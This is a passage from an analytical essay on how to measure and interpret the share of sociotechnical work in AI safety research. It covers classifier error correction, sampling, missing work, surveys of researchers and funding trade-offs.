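For a rare category, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly distort the estimate. If the specificity in the 2,000-paper example were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the raw share of 8.75% would imply a true share of 2.4%. If it were 0.97, the true share would be 7.5%. Sensitivity matters much less, since raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 only lowers the estimated true share from 5.8% to 4.4%.

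*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes. It warns that when the true rate is near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. It therefore applied the correction only to reports that an earlier screen had picked out, 78% of which were real cases. This makes the correction stable but can't recover cases the screen missed.

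The formula also becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can then grow sharply. A negative result is a sign that either the error rates don't fit the pool or the samples are too small. For example, a raw share of 4% with a specificity of 0.95 gives a corrected share of −1.3%.

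Silva and Oduro's finding that 1.1% of safety papers study people, the best-known low figure in this field, needs the same scrutiny. It rests on about 24 of 2,182 papers. They report agreement figures for other labels, such as whether an abstract mentions social harm, but not for this one. A specificity of 99% would produce about 22 false positives, so the true share could be close to zero. Missed papers would raise the share, but the model would have to miss nearly nine in ten of the papers that study people for the true share to reach 10%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that such papers are scarce in this pool and under this definition, though the exact share is uncertain.

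### Estimating the error rates

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, coders have to label a random sample of papers without seeing the model's labels. A simple random sample would contain few papers from a rare category, so coders often check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged papers. They then have to weight each group by its real size.

Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026) give a detailed example of this in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*. They used a language model to sort 22,936 papers about a type of computer simulation into biology and non-biology, then checked 150 papers with each label. Pairs of coders initially agreed on 96% of the papers. They settled 11 of the 12 disagreements by rereading the abstract, and a third coder settled the last.

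| Model's label | Papers | Checked | Really biology | Estimated biology papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7,285 | 150 | 142 | 6,897 |
| Not biology | 15,651 | 150 | 16 | 1,669 |
| **Total** | **22,936** | **300** | **158** | **8,566** |

The raw share of biology papers is 31.8%. The corrected share is 37.3%, or an estimated 8,566 of 22,936 papers. The model correctly identified 6,897 of those 8,566, a sensitivity of 0.81, and its specificity, estimated by the same method, is 0.97.

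Rates calculated directly from the 300 checked papers are wrong for the full set, because the sample contains too many papers that the model labelled as biology. In the sample, the model was right about 142 of the 158 biology papers (0.90) and 134 of the 142 others (0.94). Putting these rates into the formula would lower the share to 31.0% when it should rise to 37.3%.

Rare categories need much larger samples. In the 2,000-paper example, the 1,825 unflagged papers include 20 that the model missed. A coder who checks 150 of the unflagged papers has almost a one in five chance of finding none of these and so concluding that the model misses nothing. Estimating a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points takes about 450 papers that really are not sociotechnical.

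The margin of error should include the uncertainty in both sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a model used to judge whether comments by different reviewers were similar. The researchers redrew their sample of papers 10,000 times. Each time, they also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, based on how many pairs they had checked, and recalculated the share. The middle 95% of the results gave the margin of error. Their specificity came from 91 correct answers out of 94, so the real false-positive rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty would be tolerable for a common category but far too large for one with a true share of 5%.

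### Language models as coders of papers

In several recent tests, how well language models classified research depended heavily on the question. Models do best at finding something that an abstract states outright. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), a model searching abstracts for research methods found 99.1% of those that human coders had agreed on, and 90.5% of the methods it listed were correct. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026) had a model label each paper on AI music with one main application and, where relevant, one main technique. The model's labels matched the human ones about 94% of the time.

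Questions that need judgement or allow several answers are harder for language models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 with human coding of 536 papers. The models were 81% and 84% accurate when choosing one option, but 58% and 66% when several could apply. They did especially badly at naming a paper's main disciplines, with accuracy below 60%.

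Models can also be less accurate on rare labels. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the labels experts gave to papers. Llama 3.3 scored about 0.86 for the common label "new finding" but below 0.2 for the rare label "controversial", on a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels and where 1 is perfect.

Sociotechnical coding resembles the difficult cases because the category is often rare, the codebook allows several tags, and an abstract may not mention who took part in a study. Some of the models in these tests are old, but newer ones may not solve the problem. Huotala and colleagues found that eight newer models raised the average score only from 0.347 to 0.365, and that results differed more between literature reviews than between models. They also describe an earlier test in which GPT-4 had a specificity of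 0.996 on one medical review and 0.855 on another. Error rates from another project therefore can't replace checking a sample of one's own pool.

Even perfect labels depend on the coding rule. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), three people read 790 abstracts of language-processing papers. They judged 497 to be about alignment, and kept the 281 of those (57%) that had a sociotechnical focus and dealt with text. That share is far above most of those reported for safety research, but the search terms included "sociotechnical", "value" and "moral", and the paper uses "sociotechnical" for work on whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable. The largest approach it describes, with 75 papers, is training or adjusting models to fit people's preferences. Many of those papers would count as technical under the codebook above. Correcting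 for labelling errors can't settle which definition to use, because it only estimates what the human checkers would have found under their own rule.

### Bounds for missing work

The formula corrects labels inside the pool. For work outside it, let u be the fraction of all relevant work that the counter can't see, and s the sociotechnical share of the visible part. The visible sociotechnical work then makes up s(1 − u) of everything. At one extreme, none of the unseen work is sociotechnical and the total stays there. At the other, all of it is, which adds u:

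s(1 − u) ≤ true share ≤ s(1 − u) + u

If the visible share is 4% and 30% of the work is unseen, the lower bound is 0.04 × 0.70 = 2.8% and the upper bound is 2.8% + 30% = 32.8%. The gap between the bounds always equals the unseen share, however many visible papers the coder reads. A coder should correct the visible share for wrong labels before calculating the bounds.

The upper bound is usually unrealistic, so it helps to calculate how much of the unseen work would have to be sociotechnical to change the conclusion. For the overall share to reach 10% in this example, 24% of the unseen work would have to be sociotechnical, six times the visible share. That might be plausible if the missing work consists of internal studies of live products, but not if it is mostly interpretability posts, like those Conmy found missing from Delaney and Guest's dataset.

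The fraction u is a guess for secret work, but a second list can show how much public work a search has missed. For example, Delaney and Guest later recovered 19 papers that their first version had missed, which made up 24% of the corrected total. When Silva and Oduro checked their own collection against Roytburg and Miller's, they matched only 79% of Roytburg and Miller's papers from conferences that both studies covered. Some of the unmatched papers were probably workshop papers and demonstrations, which only Roytburg and Miller collected.

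Adding more sources can create new errors. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because researchers often post a paper online while waiting for a conference to accept it, so the same work could be counted twice. Curated lists can also contain entries that don't exist.

### Work that never becomes a paper

Some missing work is not secret at all. It produces something other than a paper, so even a perfect search of every journal and conference would miss it. Much of it deals with institutions:

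- People who draft technical standards may spend years in committee meetings, and the result is one document that often names no authors.
- Incident response teams fix a problem, notify users and change a procedure. The only record may be an internal ticket or a short public notice.
- Auditors who examine a company under contract usually deliver a confidential report to the client.
- Policy advisers write memos, answer consultations and brief officials, often without publishing anything.
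- Books and reports from think tanks, charities and governments may be public but missing from the indexes that researchers search. A count of conference papers excludes them by definition.

This probably explains part of the scarcity in the published record. Silva and Oduro found that 0.4% of safety papers used evidence from audits and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. Those figures cover papers published at ten conferences, so they would stay the same if the number of private audits doubled. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although they describe content moderation as widely deployed. They also excluded system cards, the documents that companies release with new models to report safety tests.

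Like the omission of companies' secret research, these omissions can bias the sociotechnical share in either direction. Engineers also fix filters and secure servers without writing papers, and standards can be highly technical. The omissions matter most for claims about systems-level work, because advice, audits and standards are some of the main ways people change institutions.

A coder who wants to include these outputs should count them separately, in units that suit them, such as contracts for audits and days spent for standards work. A standards document and a conference paper are too different to count as equal items. Using language models to code these outputs may also require more supervision. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a model scored how closely policy documents matched on various safety activities, and its scores differed from human experts'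 by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale.

### Two kinds of zero

When a count is zero because its rules excluded all the relevant work, it gives no information about how much of that work exists. This happened when Delaney and Guest excluded systemic safety and when Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations of AI's effects on society.

A count of zero is informative when the items searched could have qualified. Silva and Oduro found that none of their 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in the abstract, and they give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.18%. If the true rate were 0.18%, a set of that size would contain about four such papers on average and would contain none only about 2% of the time.

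That interval allows for chance but not for wrong labels or definitions. The human review found that the model had missed four papers across the whole study that named Black communities. Classing most research on social bias as ethics also made a count of zero among safety papers more likely. Stronger evidence comes from a measure that didn't depend on that classification. Of 254 papers about race in either field, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety.

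A weak detector can also produce a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault in an AI agent's conversations. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and no formula could recover the true rate from that result. If a pool contained ten sociotechnical papers, a model that catches one in five would miss all ten about 11% of the time.

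The simplest way to check whether a count of zero for some kind of work is real is to take a known study of that kind, such as Korom and colleagues' work in Nairobi clinics, and put it through each step of the method. If the search terms or the inclusion rule would reject the study, the zero is an artefact of the method.

### Papers, staff and money

Papers, staff and money can move in different directions, though many readers treat a share of papers as a measure of effort. For example, a laboratory might have 20 staff, four of whom do sociotechnical work. Those four write one paper each a year, and the other 16 write two each. Each employee costs $200,000 a year, and the laboratory spends another $6 million on computing for technical research. The next year it hires four more people to handle incidents and train users, who write no papers, and raises its computing budget to $20 million.

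| Sociotechnical share of | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Papers | 4 of 36 (11%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Spending | $0.8 million of $10 million (8%) | $1.6 million of $24.8 million (6%) |

The laboratory has doubled its sociotechnical staff, but the sociotechnical share of its papers is unchanged and the sociotechnical share of its spending has fallen. Measuring only papers and spending would therefore miss the change in staff.

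Publication policies can also make the measures differ. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public research on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company was withholding work for competitive reasons and had taken on more product development. The number of researchers could have stayed the same or grown. Comparing grants and papers from the same year can also be misleading, because a grant may lead to papers two or three years later.

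### A checklist for a published share

1. Write out the fraction in words. Check whether the denominator is safety papers, all AI papers, evaluations, grants or dollars, and which years it covers.
2. Put one well-known sociotechnical study through the search terms and the inclusion rule. If it fails, the pool can't support a claim that such studies are rare.
3. Read the coding rule and a few of the items it counted. Check whether "sociotechnical" refers to the topic or to what the researchers studied.
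4. Look for kappa and the full table of agreements and disagreements. High raw agreement means little for a rare category.
5. Look for sensitivity and specificity from a random sample of the same pool, coded by people who couldn't see the original labels. Check that the researchers weighted the sample correctly.
6. Compare the raw share with the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. If they are close, most of the counted items may be mistakes.
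7. Estimate how much work is missing and calculate the bounds. Then work out how sociotechnical the missing work would have to be to change the conclusion.
8. List the relevant outputs that the pool excludes by design, such as audits, standards and policy advice.
9. For any zero, find out how many items could have qualified and how good the coder was at spotting them.
10. Keep the claim in the unit that the researchers counted. For money, check how they coded general support grants and removed regranted funds.
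11. Look for a corrected version, and open a few of the listed items to make sure they exist.
12. Recalculate the share with the borderline items in and out. If the conclusion changes, quote the range.

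## What a low share does and does not show about the field

Suppose a count passes every check and finds that 5% of AI safety papers are sociotechnical. To conclude from this that the field is solutionist, a critic has to assume three things:

1. The pool represents the AI safety community.
2. The share reflects what researchers believe about safety, and not just what they have the time, money and incentives to do.
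3. A larger share of sociotechnical work would be better.

Whether sociotechnical work is rare, whether it is neglected, and whether technical researchers think it matters are separate questions. The work could be rare without being neglected, if a small amount is enough. It could also be neglected even if every technical researcher agrees that it matters.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
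| Is the work rare? | A corrected count, with bounds for missing work |
| Is it neglected relative to need? | Estimates of what more of it would achieve, and of who else is doing it |
| Do technical researchers deny that it matters? | Surveys of their priorities, the agendas they publish, and how they cite other communities |

Whether the pool represents the community depends partly on what it leaves out. *AI Safety for Everyone* omits forums such as LessWrong, despite calling them central to some safety communities. It also depends on who counts as a member. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Of these, 32 gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which includes philosophy. These numbers don't show the make-up of the field, because the team made an effort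 to recruit from underrepresented areas. But 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area, so it is hard to say where the technical community ends, and counting only engineers would lower the sociotechnical share.

### Belief or incentive

Bo and colleagues also asked what stops researchers from doing studies with human participants, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

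| Barrier | Technical researchers | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Effect on career | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Technical researchers blamed practical obstacles far more than doubts about whether human studies are useful, which both they and sociotechnical researchers rated 1.1. Human studies can cost far more than computational work. After losing a grant, one interviewee couldn't afford a planned study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

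This makes a low share weaker evidence of what researchers believe, but it is still some evidence. People who lack time for one kind of research are finding time for another. One person's incentives may also reflect someone else's beliefs. A doctoral student told the interviewers that their supervisor only wanted to improve on benchmarks, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" other topics while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. If supervisors and funders think human studies aren't worth supporting, junior researchers will experience that as a shortage of money and encouragement. The solutionism charge could then be true of the people who allocate resources but not of most people who write the papers.

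### Whether technical researchers deny that institutions matter

Published agendas suggest that technical researchers don't think institutions are irrelevant, which is the crudest version of the charge against them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers only technical research and excludes policy, but it calls technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. Dobbe points out that the International AI Safety Report recognises the need for approaches that combine engineering and management, though its executive summary doesn't mention them. A critic can fairly reply that such statements are easy to make and that a field's spending is better evidence of its priorities.

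Surveys would be better evidence, but one of the most detailed surveys of research priorities deliberately omitted governance and sociotechnical research, so respondents could not rate it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 specialists rate areas from a list of 105, all of them technical. Some of the rankings also depend on very few people. The top area, how abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

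Bo and colleagues came closer to testing what technical researchers think. They described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for addressing each one. Some methods involved people, such as testing an intervention with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Adding up the coefficients of their statistical model gives each group's preference for human methods, in rating points:

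| Kind of risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and current | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Less serious and current | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Serious and in the future | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Less serious and in the future | +0.03 | −0.29 |

The individual rows are only approximate because the model uses the same difference between the two groups for every risk. Even so, technical researchers preferred human methods for serious current risks, though less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did. Respondents in every discipline also valued human research more than they practised it.

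These respondents may be unusually sympathetic to research on people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together and didn't pay participants, so engineers with no interest in studying people had little reason to answer. Such research is also only part of sociotechnical work, which includes, for example, analysing the rules a hospital has to follow.

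Citations are even harder to interpret. A paper can get the label "disengagement" just by never mentioning the other field, so the label doesn't distinguish an engineer who rejects ethics research from one who has never read any. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found disengagement in most papers, nevertheless describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field. Open hostility is easier to recognise, and it was rare. They classed 32 of 3,536 papers (0.9%) as trying to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were more likely to do this than safety papers.

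### How a technical focus could do harm anyway

A technical focus can do harm through the tools it produces, even if no one denies that institutions matter. A regulator who wants evidence of safety can only ask for tests that exist. Suppose researchers have built a hundred benchmarks but no method for checking how a hospital supervises its chatbot. The regulator will require benchmarks, companies will hire people to run them, and eventually people will call a system safe if it scores well.

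Dobbe similarly argues that the technical framing of safety gets in the way of sensible policy. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that technologists alone should not decide which risks count. Companies also have a reason to encourage the process. Delaney and Guest point out that a company that develops its own evaluations can shape what regulators accept, and may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

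There is less evidence that this has already happened. Roytburg and Miller argue that each field gives policymakers an incomplete picture. They say international safety reports largely neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics offers few practical technical solutions. But according to Dobbe's summary, the risks covered in the International AI Safety Report include bias, privacy and effects on jobs. The report is more one-sided about remedies than about risks. Policy can also influence research, since a law that requires model evaluations gives researchers a reason to develop them.

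Critics can add the distraction argument, because attention and money are limited. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it step by step. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards the future.
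- Politicians write laws about future systems.

If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. They think the success of ChatGPT better explains the rise in investment, and note that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. These examples are useful, but they can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. The researchers also accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might work on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

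*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about current harms. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that debate about long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

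But members of the public can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget and a regulator has to divide its staff's time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiment doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Competition for money is less direct when a budget is growing rapidly, and expected giving to AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, but funders still have to choose what to spend each dollar on.

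The distraction argument also supports a different conclusion from the solutionism charge, because it is about which harms researchers study, while solutionism is about how they try to prevent them. A funder might move money from an institute that plans how governments should respond to a dangerous AI system to an engineer who removes bias from a hiring program. This would satisfy someone worried about distraction, since the money would go to a present harm instead of a future catastrophe, but it would also make the field more technical by replacing institutional work with engineering.

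### Dividing the work and joining it up

Defenders of the field can accept a low share and explain it as division of labour. Technical researchers build and test models, governance specialists design rules, and ethics scholars study how AI affects people. If the pool contains mostly technical researchers' work, its sociotechnical share will be low no matter how much work the other two groups do.

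Some technical problems also need solving however well institutions work. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated eight areas as highly important but too difficult for $10 million over two years to make much difference. Some involved security, such as controlling who has access to a model, and others involved understanding how a model reasons. A well-run hospital that uses a model can't prevent its theft from the developer's data centre. Institutions can also depend on technical progress. Delaney and Guest note that several governments were considering rules to make AI decisions explainable in certain settings, which would probably require big advances in interpretability.

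Technical work may still be necessary even with better institutions. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so correcting those failings would be enough. They reply that almost any accident involves a human failing if one traces the decisions back far enough, which makes the claim trivially true and no help in deciding what to do. Once someone specifies which failings to correct and how, the plan may well include studying the dangerous systems.

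Defenders can also use the scoping argument, that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on. This is a fair complaint about some proposals, but sociotechnical measures can be specific, and many don't change the model at all. For example, Penda Health asked its clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

Vague questions also remain when engineers take over. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that defining a bad output is the really hard part, and said they had assumed in their own work that someone else had already defined it.

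Critics have a stronger reply to the division of labour: someone still has to combine the groups' work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe an arrangement in which one group handles fairness and another handles alignment, and neither asks how their work interacts. This can help the groups present a shared position to regulators without settling their disagreements. But both groups can neglect the problems they share, and each may reinvent tools the other already has. If safety is a property of the whole system, as Dobbe argues, accidents will arise from those neglected problems.

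Those who defend a low share by appealing to the division of labour should be able to show that technical and sociotechnical work gets combined. The available evidence is not encouraging. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified only 59 papers, or 1.7%, as serious attempts to bridge safety and ethics.

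Work that bridges AI safety and AI ethics isn't necessarily sociotechnical either. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would test both whether a model resists attacks and whether it treats groups fairly, but engineers could run it without studying users.

A count of papers would also miss some ways of combining technical and sociotechnical work. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) mentions the Ethics and Society Review, a scheme that tries to make project funding depend on whether researchers engage with ethical and social questions. The scheme could improve dozens of technical projects without increasing the number of sociotechnical papers.

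### How much would be enough

To show that sociotechnical work is neglected, a critic needs some measure of how much of it the field should have. The people closest to the field's strategy seem to think that non-technical work needs more support. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. The organisers asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let each person choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15%.

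This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community's leaders believe only in technical fixes. It doesn't show that they consider technical research unimportant, because they may think it already has enough money. It also doesn't show much demand for what critics such as Dobbe want, because lobbying a government is very different from studying how a clinic uses an alert tool. The sample is narrow. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos to read, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

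Another way to assess need is to start from unsolved problems. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list the unsolved problems at each stage of managing the risks of advanced AI and name who is best placed to solve them. They warn that an area with few listed problems may still be important, because it may be too poorly understood for anyone to state its problems clearly yet. They also separate questions on which experts disagree from those where experts agree on what to do but organisations haven't done it. More papers would help with the disagreements but would do little to get organisations to follow existing advice.

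Delaney and Guest suggest that governments and philanthropists should consider what companies have little incentive to do. Otherwise they may pay for research that companies would have done anyway. This is a good argument for funding independent studies of deployed products, since companies have commercial and legal reasons not to publicise the harm their products do.

A topic that companies rarely publish on may still be funded elsewhere. Companies had published very little on building AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, but a British government agency was already putting £59 million into it. A well-studied area may also still need outside money. Companies do plenty of safety evaluations, but Delaney and Guest want others to fund evaluations too, because a company has an incentive to set tests that its own models will pass. They add that funders should consider how promising the research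 is, whether it could do harm, and whether they are well placed to support it.

None of this implies that technical and sociotechnical work should have equal shares. It isn't even clear whether that would mean equal funding or equal numbers of papers. Interviewees gave Bo and colleagues costs of $300,000 for a study with people and $1,000 for a computational paper. At those costs, a funder that splits its money equally gets 300 computational papers for every human study, so the sociotechnical share of papers is 0.3%. If it funds equal numbers of papers instead, human studies take 99.7% of the money. Typical costs are surely closer together than that, but with any large difference, equal funding would still produce very unequal numbers of papers, and vice versa.

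A more sensible funder would ask what the next $300,000 could achieve in each kind of work. A field trial that would reveal that clinicians ignore a warning about a dangerous drug may be worth more than another 300 benchmark papers. But if engineers still can't stop the tool from inventing doses, the money might do more good in the laboratory.
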